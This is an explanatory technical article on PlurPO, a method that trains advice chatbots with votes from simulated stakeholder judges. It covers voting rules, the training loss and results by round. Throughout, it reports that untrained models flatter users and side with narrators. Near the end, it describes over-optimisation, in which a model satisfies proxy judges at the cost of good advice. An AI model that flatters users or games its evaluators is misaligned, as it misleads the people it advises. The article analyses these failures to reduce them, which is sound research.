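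Their experiment with irrelevant texts is more troubling for anyone designing a voting prompt. After reading articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the voters simulated by both GPT-5.1 and Gemini softened by 0.75 points, over three times as much as the real people who had spent the event discussing policy. Evidently, just putting a text before the question affects the answer. A PlurPO judge always answers after reading the user's story and perhaps a draft, so a developer should check whether the votes stay the same when the length or order of the prompt changes.

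PlurPO's judges don't revise their opinions after a briefing, so their first reactions matter more, and these can be wrong too. Before any briefing, GPT-5.1's simulated voters averaged 4.5 on one of the hostile statements, while the real voters averaged 7.7. The simulated voters started out too mild but later became more hostile when the real voters did not, so it's hard to predict whether a simulated ex-husband will be too forgiving or too bitter.

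Systematic errors of this kind do more harm than random ones. If a judge occasionally misreads a story, the mistakes vary in direction and mostly slow the training down. But if the supervisor's stock mother-in-law votes against moving abroad on every prompt where a couple is considering it, the model learns to discourage couples from moving.

Better prompting has not solved the problem. When Wali and Tayyab let the simulated voters discuss the issues with each other, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction on only one of the five questions about the opposing party, down from four, but Gemini's exaggeration grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human shift. According to the PlurPO instructions for adapting the method, users can add short guidelines to the voting prompt when judges keep making the same mistake, such as inventing complaints that aren't in the story, but these guidelines have had only small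 effects.

The comparison with the 2019 event has limits. The real voters took part in moderated discussions and heard from experts, while the simulated voters in the main experiment only read the briefings. Five questions about party rivalry are also a narrow basis for conclusions about people such as flatmates and sisters. Developers have since released stronger models than the five tested, but those releases don't improve a supervisor like Qwen3-8B, and PlurPO's trials of stronger supervisor models gave mixed results.

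### One model and one side of the story

In the default version of PlurPO, the same model writes the first round of drafts and votes on them, so it can miss the same problem in both steps. Suppose it doesn't recognise that checking a partner's phone every night can be a form of control. Its drafts won't mention this, and the simulated partner won't veto a draft for leaving it out. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because they would all rely on the same knowledge. Freezing the supervisor stops its standards from changing along with the trained model, but its blind spots also remain through all three rounds.

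The judges also have only the user's account of the quarrel. If a user writes that his sister screamed at him over a borrowed suit, but leaves out that he wore it to her wedding and arrived drunk, the simulated sister can't object on those grounds, even though they may well be the real sister's best argument. A supervisor that tries to fill such gaps risks inventing complaints, but if it relies only on the user's account, the user decides which facts are considered.

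How the user tells the story can also affect the votes. The supervisor is one of the models from the PlurPO experiments before training. When given each side's version of a conflict, these untrained models cleared both narrators of blame in 63% of cases. Asking the supervisor to speak for the other person is meant to counteract this tendency to side with the narrator, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't measure how well it works.

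The paired stories used to test the trained model could also test the votes. For example, a sister is a stakeholder in her brother's account of a quarrel and the user in her own. Her simulated verdict on whether he was right should be the same in both, apart from differences due to facts that only one account mentions. If it often changed, the votes would depend more on who was telling the story than on whose interests were at stake.

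### Replacing some of the votes with human ones

Training on real people's answers can improve a simulator. Wu and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's stance score from 38.8 to 49.9 by rewarding it for matching real commenters' stances, emotions and values as well as their overall responses. Training it only to copy the comments lowered the score to 22.7, because the model picked up the comments' tone but often took the opposite side. They also asked 111 people to write a reply to a Reddit post and compare it with three simulated versions. The reward-trained model's version came closest most often, in 41% of cases, compared with 31% for the untrained model with step-by-step reasoning.

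Such training can bring a model's answers closer to people's, but it can also have side effects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small Llama model on the distribution of people's answers to opinion surveys. On questions it had not seen, the average distance between its answers and theirs fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. PlurPO's supervisor never talks to users, so a developer could specialise it in predicting people's reactions without making the chatbot worse at anything else.

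Developers can also have people check some of the votes. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for choosing which votes to check. In their set-up, a small model predicts which of two responses each person would prefer, and the developer can replace only a fraction of these predictions with true answers. WAPA looks for predictions that are probably wrong, and gives extra weight to people whose preferences the model represents badly.

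To find the likely errors, it compares the small model with three larger ones. Let p be the small model's probability that a person prefers the first response, and μ the average probability from the larger models. The expected squared error of the small model's prediction is then

s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model predicts 90% and the larger ones predict 30%, s is 0.57. If they all predict 90%, s is only 0.09. If the small model predicts 50%, s is 0.25 whatever the larger models predict. A confident prediction that conflicts with the larger models' predictions is therefore more worth checking than one near 50%. In this respect WAPA differs from the common approach of asking people about the most uncertain cases.

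WAPA then multiplies this error by two weights. One is higher for members of any group the developer prioritises. The other is higher for people whom the current labels represent poorly. It depends on U, which is one minus the person's average squared error. In the main experiments this weight is (U + 0.5)⁻⁶, so someone with U = 0.75 counts about 1.6 times as much as someone with U = 0.85. The method updates U after each choice, so a person's weight falls as the labels represent them better.

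Models trained with true answers for 20% of the comparisons recovered 75 to 86% of the average improvement from using true answers for all of them. Checking the most uncertain predictions, with the same priorities, recovered only 40 to 49%. But the total improvement was small. WAPA beat the strongest competing method by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale of predictive accuracy. Judging by the published percentages, the whole gap between using AI labels and using true answers was only about one to three points.

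The people in these training experiments were also synthetic. Ding and colleagues took the true answers from an existing collection of role-played characters and revealed them as if someone had just asked for them. Real people took part only at the end, when 13 raters ranked responses by how well they suited the characters. On average, they ranked WAPA's responses about level with those of a model trained on all the true answers, but they ranked that model's responses first more often, in 38% of cases against 27% for WAPA's. The results support WAPA's way of choosing what to check, but they don't show that collecting 20% of the votes from humans would correct the errors of a panel of simulated stakeholders.

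To use the method in PlurPO, a developer would let p be the probability of a veto. One round on 1,000 prompts involves 40,000 verdicts, so checking 20% would take 8,000 human judgements. If the votes depend only on the stance, four judges and two stances make eight questions per prompt, or 8,000 in all, and checking 20% of those would take 1,600 judgements. These judgements would also remain valid in later rounds if the developer kept the same prompts and panels.

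WAPA finds errors through disagreement between models, so it is weakest at finding the errors they share, which is where PlurPO most needs help. If all four models are 95% sure that the mother-in-law would object, s is below 0.05 and her verdict goes to the back of the queue for human judgement, even if the models share a stereotype about her. To catch such errors, a developer would have to set aside some of the human judgements for verdicts chosen at random. These judgements would rarely come from the user's actual relatives. They might come from volunteers who have been in a similar position, who would also know only what the user had written.

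## Turning the votes into preference pairs

PlurPO combines the four verdicts on each draft into a single pass or fail, then pairs passing drafts with failing ones for the same prompt.

### The unanimity rule

Let v_j(y) be 1 if judge j accepts draft y, and 0 if judge j vetoes it. The overall verdict is the product of the four votes:

A(y) = v_1(y) × v_2(y) × v_3(y) × v_4(y)

A single veto makes the product zero, so the draft fails. Draft y is preferred to draft z when A(y) = 1 and A(z) = 0. Two drafts with the same overall verdict never form a pair.

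If a of the n drafts pass, there are a × (n − a) possible pairs. With ten drafts, two passes give 2 × 8 = 16 pairs, and five passes give 25, the maximum. If none or all ten pass, there are no pairs, so the prompt contributes nothing to that round.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not say whether they train on every possible pair, so anyone rebuilding the method has to decide. Using every pair gives a prompt with five passing drafts nearly three times the weight of a prompt with one. It also makes a prompt's only passing draft the preferred response in nine pairs. If that draft cites a conference rule that doesn't exist, the model trains on the invented rule nine times as part of a preferred response.

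Samples of drafts from each round give a rough estimate of how many preference pairs the votes yield. In the first round, 15% of the drafts that took an explicit side passed. If every draft passed independently at that rate, 19% of prompts would have no passing draft, and the average prompt would give about 12 pairs. By the third round the pass rate was 27%, which would raise the average to about 18. But drafts with the same stance tend to get the same verdicts, so the real share of prompts with no pairs is probably higher.

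The rule treats a draft with one veto the same as a draft with four. It also never compares two passing drafts, so the model can't learn from the votes that one acceptable reply is kinder or more useful than another. But the rule avoids a weakness of ordinary comparisons, where the less bad of two bad responses still wins. If every draft is unacceptable to someone, PlurPO doesn't train the model to prefer any of them.

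### A worked example

To compare the unanimity rule with others, suppose each judge also rated their approval of each reply from 0 to 1 and vetoed anything below 0.5. Here are invented scores for three replies to the researcher who wants an AI to write their conference reviews.

| Draft | User | Paper authors | Area chair | Partner | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
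| Blunt criticism | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.650 | 0.2 | 0.097 |
| Advice against it, with help in declining the reviews | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.6 | 0.151 |

Single-rater preference learning, which considers only the user's judgement, selects the endorsement. The blunt criticism has the highest mean. The offer of help has the highest minimum and the highest product, and is also the choice under the unanimity rule. PlurPO would form two pairs, with the offer of help preferred to each of the other drafts.

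The user and the partner like the endorsement best, and the paper authors and the area chair like the blunt criticism best, so the offer of help is nobody's first choice. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, would therefore eliminate it first. The offer of help also loses a straight vote against the blunt criticism by two to one, with the partner indifferent.

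Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, found a similar sensitivity in a system where a jury of simulated raters ranks candidate responses. Changing the voting rule could change the winner. Freedman chose instant-runoff voting because language models tend to write clusters of near-identical drafts, which can split the support of like-minded jurors under other rules. PlurPO's judges consider each draft separately, so their votes can't split this way. But near-copies still affect the weights. If a copy of the only passing draft replaces a failing one, the number of possible pairs rises from 9 to 16.

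In this example, only the user's veto stops the model from learning to give blunt criticism. Without the user's vote, the criticism passes because the other three judges all accept it. The two pairs become blunt criticism over endorsement and help over endorsement, so training favours criticism as much as help. The mean and the product of the remaining scores are both highest for the criticism, and the minimum is tied at 0.6.

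That protection depends on the judges reading the draft. If they see only the stance label, the user's vote can allow or block criticism, but it can't favour considerate criticism over harsh criticism.

### The case for a veto

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat the stakeholders' views as a constraint on the response, rather than adding them up, to avoid problems like the "tyranny of the majority". In the example, the paper authors and the area chair both want honest reviews, so if the views were added up, together they would outweigh the user. A veto rule prevents this because any one stakeholder can reject a response.

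Vetoes also don't require the judges to score on a common scale. The blunt criticism has the highest mean score by only 0.025, and if the area chair had given it 0.7 instead of 0.9, the offer of help would have had the highest mean. Nobody knows whether a simulated area chair's 0.9 means as much as a simulated user's 0.9. With vetoes, each judge only has to decide whether a draft is acceptable. The result then depends heavily on the threshold. If the judges vetoed everything below 0.65, all three drafts would fail.

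*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues more generally for learning from rejections. The question "which response is better?" has no complete answer, because the right amounts of detail, warmth and caution depend on each other and on who is asking. Models therefore learn shortcuts, such as agreeing with the user. It is more reliable to ask what is wrong with a response, because people can check each fault separately. Each prohibition permanently rules out some responses, so after enough of them, whatever remains should be roughly acceptable. This is a position paper without new experiments, but it cites earlier work in which models improved at mathematics when training only penalised wrong answers.

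The argument fits PlurPO less well than it seems to. Quan Cheng's examples of checkable faults include factual errors, self-contradictions and instructions for writing malware, which are wrong whoever is asking. But a simulated sister's objection depends on the whole story, as a preference does. Quan Cheng also accepts that helpfulness and tone, which are a large part of good advice, may be hard to define by prohibitions. And PlurPO doesn't only train the model on what to avoid, since every pair also contains a draft to imitate.

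A veto rule still has the advantage of not rewarding extra flattery once the simulated user finds a draft acceptable, even if the judges enjoy it. In the example, raising the user's approval from 0.6 to 1.0 would increase a draft's mean approval but not change its verdict.

### What people accept as a compromise

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which way of combining interests people find fairest. Participants in the United States chose the best compromise among three health-policy proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one scenario, the first proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for one group and $1 for the other two. The second cut it by $1 for one group and $101 for the other two. The third cut it by $51 for everyone.

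The second proposal has the highest sum (203, against 153 for the third), but the third has the highest product (132,651, against 10,201 for the second). The choice between the blunt criticism and the offer of help is similar, because one draft pleases most of the panel but leaves one person with very little.

In scenarios where the sum and the product led to different proposals, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When participants also saw charts of the options, the share matching the product rose to between 67% and 76%. Participants also preferred the product to the minimum where those two led to different proposals.

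Moore and colleagues place all three methods on one scale of aversion to inequality. The sum has none, the minimum has the most possible, and the product lies between them. PlurPO's rule can be read as either the minimum or the product, because the two are equal when votes are yes or no. A single zero makes both zero. They differ only when approval comes in degrees. Suppose one draft scores 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and another scores 0.6 from everyone. The second draft has the higher minimum, but the first has the higher product. Both pass under PlurPO, so it ranks neither above the other.

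People's dislike of judging by the minimum is therefore not evidence against PlurPO. PlurPO's rule matches their reluctance to leave anyone with almost nothing, and it doesn't go on to sacrifice large gains for small improvements to the lowest score. But the participants were outsiders comparing known amounts of money or time. People in a quarrel may be less willing to compromise, and the amounts at stake are rarely known.

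Moore and colleagues also warn that the product can cause problems when values fall below one, so they kept every value at one or above. Multiplying all approval scores in the worked example by 100 meets that condition without changing the ranking.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) as the work closest to their own objective. The paper defines a politically neutral response as one with maximum equal approval. Finding one takes two steps. The first step removes every response for which there is an alternative that one side likes more and the other likes no less. Economists call the remaining set the Pareto frontier. The second step selects the response on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Without the first step, a response that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly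 balanced.

In the worked example, the user and the partner are on one side, and the paper authors and the area chair are on the other. The two sides' average approval is 0.95 and 0.10 for the endorsement, 0.40 and 0.90 for the blunt criticism, and 0.60 and 0.65 for the offer of help. All three drafts are on the frontier, and the offer of help has by far the smallest gap.

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants rated responses from five leading models without knowing which model wrote each one. On every issue, at least one response had an average approval above 0.60 from both sides, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong approval.

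Responses that gave each side one short paragraph won most often, on 60% of the issues. Their average approval was 0.68 among people on the conservative side and 0.69 among those on the liberal side. Approval was only slightly higher, at about 0.75, for responses that argued for the participant's own side. Abortion was an exception, where the conservative side's approval was 26% lower for the balanced response.

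This result is encouraging for PlurPO because real people who disagree deeply could often approve of the same response. But an average of 0.60 is only moderate, and many people could still have disapproved. A veto for every individual is a much harder test to pass. The participants also judged answers to political questions, not advice that would change their own lives. Giving each side a paragraph may be a fair way to answer a question about gun control, but it doesn't much help someone who has to decide tonight whether to apologise.

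### Deadlock and blandness

A rule that requires everyone's consent often produces no decision. A veto in PlurPO leaves the untrained model as it was, just as a veto in a legislature leaves the existing law in force. The untrained model usually sides with the user, so a simulated user who rejects all criticism can keep the model flattering them on a prompt even if no flattering draft is accepted. In the extreme case, one model's simulated stakeholders vetoed every draft, so there was nothing to train it on.

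Deadlock also means the model isn't trained directly on cases where somebody has to be disappointed, though what it learns from easier prompts may carry over.

A developer could break deadlocks by choosing the draft with the highest minimum approval. Suppose the user's approval of the offer of help drops from 0.6 to 0.45. All three drafts now fail, but the offer of help still has the highest minimum, 0.45 against 0.2 and 0.1. The model would then learn from a reply that one judge finds unacceptable. Sampling more drafts takes more computation but avoids this problem, because one draft that everyone accepts ends the deadlock.

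The opposite worry is that responses win agreement too easily. Almost any panel would accept "It might help to talk this through with everyone involved", even though it would help almost nobody. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a simple example of what it calls mediocrity promotion, involving three kinds of reader and three lengths of summary.

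| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score. But under the Bradley-Terry formula it wins just over half of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO trained on everyone's pooled choices favours it. A veto rule gives the same result if readers veto anything that scores 0, because only the medium summary passes. Shirali and colleagues count this result as a failure because their goal is the highest average, but it is the right result if the goal is to leave no reader with a worthless summary.

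The available figures suggest that PlurPO did not make the model noncommittal. The share of responses with explicit endorsement or criticism rose from 12% to 28% on general advice questions and from 16% to 86% on statements of harmful intent. Neutral responses fell from 33% to 10% on the harmful statements. They rose from 4% to 6% on general advice, still below the 10% in human replies.

One likely reason is that the supervisor has to label each draft as either endorsing or pushing back, so no separate category rewards neutrality. However, these figures measure only which side a response takes. A response can firmly tell someone they were wrong and still give only vague advice about what to do next.

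### Objections that deserve no weight

Suppose a woman writes that her husband hits her and asks whether she should leave. The supervisor would probably list the husband as a stakeholder, and a faithful simulation of him would veto any reply that supported her leaving. The simulated user would presumably veto any reply that told her to stay. No draft would pass, so the model would learn nothing from a prompt where good advice matters a great deal.

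A worse outcome is possible if the supervisor portrays the woman as resigned to her marriage. She and her husband might then both accept a reply that encourages her to stay. If the rest of the panel agreed, that reply would become the preferred response and the one that supported her leaving would become the rejected response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that some of their prompts mention abuse, but they don't report separate results for those prompts.

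The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism can exclude such objections. Contractualist theories base right and wrong on what people could agree to. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. The husband's refusal doesn't settle the matter, because his reason for objecting to a principle that lets people leave violent partners is far weaker than his wife's reason for wanting one.

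Like Scanlon's test, PlurPO counts each person's objection separately and doesn't let many small benefits to others outweigh it. But PlurPO's judges say whether a person would find one reply in one quarrel acceptable, while Scanlon's test concerns which general principles a person could reasonably reject.

Because of this difference, more accurate simulated votes don't always produce better labels. A supervisor that correctly predicts the violent husband's reaction gives PlurPO a worse label than one that portrays every husband as fair-minded. For the overworked researcher, accurate votes and fair-minded votes would mostly agree, because the paper authors' likely objection is also reasonable. The two differ when a stakeholder benefits from mistreating the user, as with a manager who relies on unpaid overtime or a parent who wants to control an adult child's money.

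A developer could ask judges to give a reason for each veto, then have the supervisor decide whether the reason is good enough. That could exclude the husband's objection. But whose objections count would then depend on the supervisor's moral views, which are part of what the simulated panel is meant to correct. Reading a sample of the reasons would at least show how often vetoes like his occur.

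### Does the user come first?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues claim that PlurPO puts the user first as long as nobody else is harmed. Taken literally, that is a different rule, which would discard every draft that a stakeholder vetoes and then choose the remaining draft the user likes best. In the worked example, the three stakeholders accept the blunt criticism and the offer of help. The user gives these 0.2 and 0.6, so this rule would choose the offer of help.

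The literal rule gives the same result as PlurPO here, but small changes to the example would make their results differ. If the user's approval of the offer of help fell to 0.45, PlurPO would reach a deadlock, while the literal rule would still choose the offer of help. Suppose instead that another draft gave the same advice more warmly and scored 0.9 from the user and 0.6 from everyone else. The literal rule would choose the warmer draft, while PlurPO would treat the two drafts as equally good.

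Under the unanimity rule, the user has one veto out of four, the same power as the area chair. The user's priority comes instead from the drafts, which answer the user's question and, in most cases, take the user's side. Stakeholders can veto a reply even if following it would do them no harm. A partner, for example, can block one for its stance or tone.

The literal rule would bring back some reward for pleasing the user, but only among drafts that the stakeholders had already accepted. It would also be an alternative to dropping the user's vote when the simulated user rejects nearly all criticism. The user's opinion would still favour help over scolding, but it could no longer block both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't test this version.

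### What happens to disagreement

Reducing four verdicts to one discards information about how divided the panel was. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how such choices affect a trained model. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts, and the raters disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways.

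| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only cases of full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. The poor result from requiring full agreement is weak evidence for this, because that version had much less data. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so only around 260 of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs would remain. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative, because both give each response a single label but the average also reflects the strength of the minority's view. Averaging reduced toxicity considerably more than majority voting did.

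PlurPO keeps disputed drafts, which the full-agreement filter discarded, and uses them in training as rejected responses, even if they have only one veto. But it ignores the number of vetoes, which a developer could use without collecting more votes. In the worked example, the endorsement has two vetoes and the blunt criticism has one. Counting them would give a third pair, with the criticism preferred to the endorsement. It is uncertain whether this would help, since it would also teach the model to scold.

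A theorem by Shirali and colleagues seems at first to support a unanimity rule. They assume that several types of people each compare the same two responses and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Given enough data, a model trained directly on only the comparisons where all types agree then maximises the average score across types.

The reason is a neat property of the formula. Let d_u be the lead of the first response over the second for type u. The odds that this type picks the first response are e^(d_u). The odds that all types pick the first, rather than all picking the second, are the product of these separate odds, or e raised to the sum of the leads. So when everyone agrees,

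P(all chose the first) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d_1 + d_2 + …))

Suppose three people have leads of 2, −0.5 and −0.5. The sum is 1, so 73% of their unanimous choices favour the first response, even though two of the three mildly prefer the second. All three agree only 17% of the time, so the method discards the other 83% of comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of rater, any training loss of this kind that reliably finds the best average must ignore every comparison on which raters disagree. In their test with three simulated types, training on choices that all three agreed on raised the model's match with the true average from 67% to 72%. But they got those choices by resampling the raters' preferences for each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

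PlurPO's four judges agree that the preferred draft is acceptable, but they don't have to agree that it is better, so its pairs are not unanimous in this sense. In the worked example, the user and the partner like the endorsement more than the offer of help, and the paper authors and the area chair like the blunt criticism more than the offer of help. The method of Shirali and colleagues would therefore discard both of PlurPO's pairs. It also aims for the highest average, which the blunt criticism has in this example.

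The same researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum of people's scores, such as the average, gives a well-defined goal when the data consist of comparisons. Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores, so the user's scores in the worked example would fit the same choices equally well if 1 were added to each. The average would still rank the drafts the same way, but the product would favour the blunt criticism instead of the offer of help, and the minimum would rank those two equally.

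PlurPO avoids this problem because its judges give absolute verdicts. An acceptance places a draft above a fixed threshold, and nobody can shift the scores without changing some votes. This is a good reason to collect vetoes instead of rankings when a method is meant to protect the least satisfied person.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't compare the unanimity rule with other ways of counting the same votes, so we still don't know how much the rule contributes to PlurPO's results. A developer who stored each judge's verdicts could build new pairs by majority vote or by number of vetoes and train a model on each set. The first round would need no new votes, but later rounds would, because each model would write different drafts.

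## Updating the model and deciding when to stop

Each round ends by updating the trained model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use Iterative RPO, a variant of DPO that Pang, Yuan and colleagues developed for reasoning problems (*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, 2024). Iterative RPO assigns every preference pair a number called the loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

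### The loss, term by term

Let π(y) be the probability the trained model gives to response y for the user's prompt, and π_ref(y) the probability given by a frozen reference copy. The log-ratio r(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) measures how far training has moved that response. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and +5 if the response has become about 148 times as likely. With w for the preferred response, l for the rejected one and n for the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in w, the loss is

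L = −log σ(β × (r(w) − r(l))) − (α / n) × log π(w)

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which compares the two responses. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and β sets how much a given difference in log-ratios counts. The second term is the likelihood term. It is weighted by α and falls as the preferred response becomes more probable. Dividing by n keeps long responses from dominating this term.

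Suppose β is 0.1, the preferred response has a log-ratio of +5 and the rejected one has −3. The margin is 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8, and the contrast term is −log σ(0.8) = 0.371, down from 0.693 before training. If the model's negative log-probability for the preferred response averages 1.2 per token, an α of 0.5 adds 0.6, for a total of 0.971.

The contrast term depends only on the gap between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −9 would also give a margin of 0.8 and a contrast term of 0.371, although the preferred response would then be only about a third as likely as it was at the start. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that training can therefore lower the probability of both responses, and that the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair because all probabilities sum to one. In PlurPO, no simulated judge would have voted on those responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions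 of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) used DPO to train a Llama 3 model on summaries and found that many of the preferred summaries had become much less likely after one pass through the data, and that more training made this worse.

The likelihood term counteracts this. In Pang and colleagues' experiments on school mathematics, the preferred solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the extra term. Accuracy after one round was 61.8% without the term and 73.1% with it. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) likewise found that a similar term largely prevented the decline. But in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), adding the term to repeated rounds of a DPO variant made the results worse, apparently because it narrowed the range of what the model wrote.

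The two terms also matter most at different stages. If the preferred response in the worked example has 200 tokens, a small rise in its log-probability reduces the contrast term about twelve times as much as the likelihood term (0.031 against 0.0025 per unit). As the margin grows, the contrast term's effect shrinks while the likelihood term's stays the same. The two effects are equal at a margin of about 3.7, and beyond that the model mostly learns to copy the preferred response.

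### The published settings

| Setting | Value for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| β | 0.1 |
| α | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LoRA rank, scaling and dropout | 16, 32 and 0.05 |
| Pairs per update | 8 on each processor |
| Maximum length of prompt and response | 3,072 tokens |
| Passes through the pairs in each round | 1 |
| Rounds | 3 |

LoRA trains a model with fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, the correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA's scaling factor is also usually called alpha, so a configuration file may list two unrelated alphas, here 32 and 0.5.

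Anyone adapting existing Iterative RPO code should check which model it uses as the reference. Pang and colleagues replace the reference after every round with the model that round produced. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe their reference as the model being trained, as it was at initialisation. A fixed reference penalises drift that builds up over several rounds, whereas replacing the reference each round removes the penalty for earlier drift.

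### What the likelihood term does in PlurPO

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 advice questions with six values of α, and evaluated the results on another 1,000 questions. They wanted a model that endorsed users about as often as people did and rarely showed role confusion (answering as a character in the user's story).

| α | Action endorsement rate | Role confusion |
|---|---|---|
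| 0 (plain DPO) | 80.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 57.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 43.4% | 7.8% |
| 0.7 | 49.4% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 33.2% | 12.9% |
| Human replies | 52.7% | |

The endorsement rates have margins of error of about five or six points, so the rise between 0.6 and 0.7 may be noise, but the overall trend is much too large to be. The model trained with plain DPO learned from the same kind of votes, yet it scored close to the untrained model's 83%, which was measured on a different set of questions. The likelihood term therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

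This is odd, because the likelihood term doesn't use the rejected drafts. It only trains the model to copy the accepted ones, and in the first round 90% of the accepted drafts that took a side endorsed the user. Why would copying them make the model less flattering?

One possible answer is that the special drafting instructions make challenges more common. Challenges appear in 9% of the first round's drafts but 2% of the untrained model's ordinary responses, so copying a typical draft would make the model more critical even if the votes were random. The new model would then write more critical drafts in the next round, as it did. If this is right, the model learns a good deal from the drafting instructions and perhaps less from the stakeholders' objections.

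The experiment without stakeholder votes is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since it used the same drafting procedure and the endorsement rate rose. But the model picked the preferred drafts itself in that experiment, and it may well have picked the flattering ones. Either shuffling the verdicts among a prompt's drafts while keeping α at 0.5 or training on the accepted drafts alone would separate the two effects. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, training on the accepted solutions alone made the rejected ones more likely as well, and accuracy reached only 65.2%.

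The likelihood term also doesn't reduce flattery in every case. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried it on a second kind of preference pair, in which the preferred draft took the same stance as a real person's reply to the same question. Plain DPO worked best on these pairs, but the endorsement rate on advice questions still ended at 89%. By the third pass, the model separated the preferred and rejected drafts in every training pair, with an average margin of about 10, yet it had not become less flattering on new questions.

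### Answering as a character in the story

Some trained models replied to users as if they had been there, for instance by describing how hurt they felt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training objective is the cause, and the share of such replies rises from 0.6% to 12.9% as α increases, which supports their suspicion. If both drafts in a pair speak as the user's sister, the contrast term does little to favour or discourage her voice, but the likelihood term raises the probability of everything in the accepted draft, including the voice.

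To fix this, they add one round in which the supervisor answers a different question. The trained model writes ten responses to each prompt, and the supervisor classifies each as coming from an assistant or from a stakeholder. Every assistant response is treated as preferred to every stakeholder response, and the model trains on these pairs with the same settings as before.

This reduced role confusion from 3.4% to 0.6% on advice questions and from 26.7% to 4.9% on statements of harmful intent, where about one reply in twenty still came from a character. The tuning used only advice questions, so it could not have revealed that the problem was much worse on statements of harmful intent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps the plain drafts rarely objected to a harmful plan, so more of the accepted drafts came from stakeholders.

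Role confusion does not appear to have made PlurPO look more effective than it was, though it could have, because a reply from an injured girlfriend is likely to count as criticism of the user. The endorsement rate on harmful statements was 2.7% before the extra round and 2.8% after it. On advice questions it went from 45.0% to 48.9%, which is within the margin of error.

### Results by round

The counts in this table follow from the published rates and the number of responses, out of 1,000, that took an explicit side. They exclude the extra round for role confusion.

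| | Endorsement rate, advice | Endorsements | Criticisms | Endorsement rate, harmful statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.6% | 95 | 20 | 52.3% |
| Round 1 | 83.4% | 126 | 25 | 9.2% |
| Round 2 | 70.1% | 141 | 60 | 4.1% |
| Round 3 | 45.0% | 126 | 154 | 2.7% |

On advice questions, the trained model explicitly endorsed users somewhat more often than the untrained one (126 times against 95), but the endorsement rate fell because explicit criticism became nearly eight times as common. On harmful statements, most of the change came in the first round. A developer who only wanted the model to stop approving of harmful plans could have stopped there, with less computation and perhaps less role confusion.

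The rate on advice questions was falling faster at the end, by 25 points in the third round compared with 13 in the second. In mathematics, Pang and colleagues saw the gains shrink instead, as accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and finally 81.6%. They knew the correct answers, so they could see when the improvement ended, and they used 1,000 held-out problems to decide how long to train in each round. An endorsement rate has no natural stopping point, because a model can always become more critical.

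### Over-optimisation

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the continuing fall to over-optimisation. PlurPO trains the model to give responses acceptable to four simulated judges. This is a proxy for the real goal, which is for the model to endorse and criticise users about as often as a reasonable person would. At first, improving the proxy also serves the real goal, because the untrained model flatters too much. Once training has corrected that, making responses more acceptable to the judges can make the advice worse.

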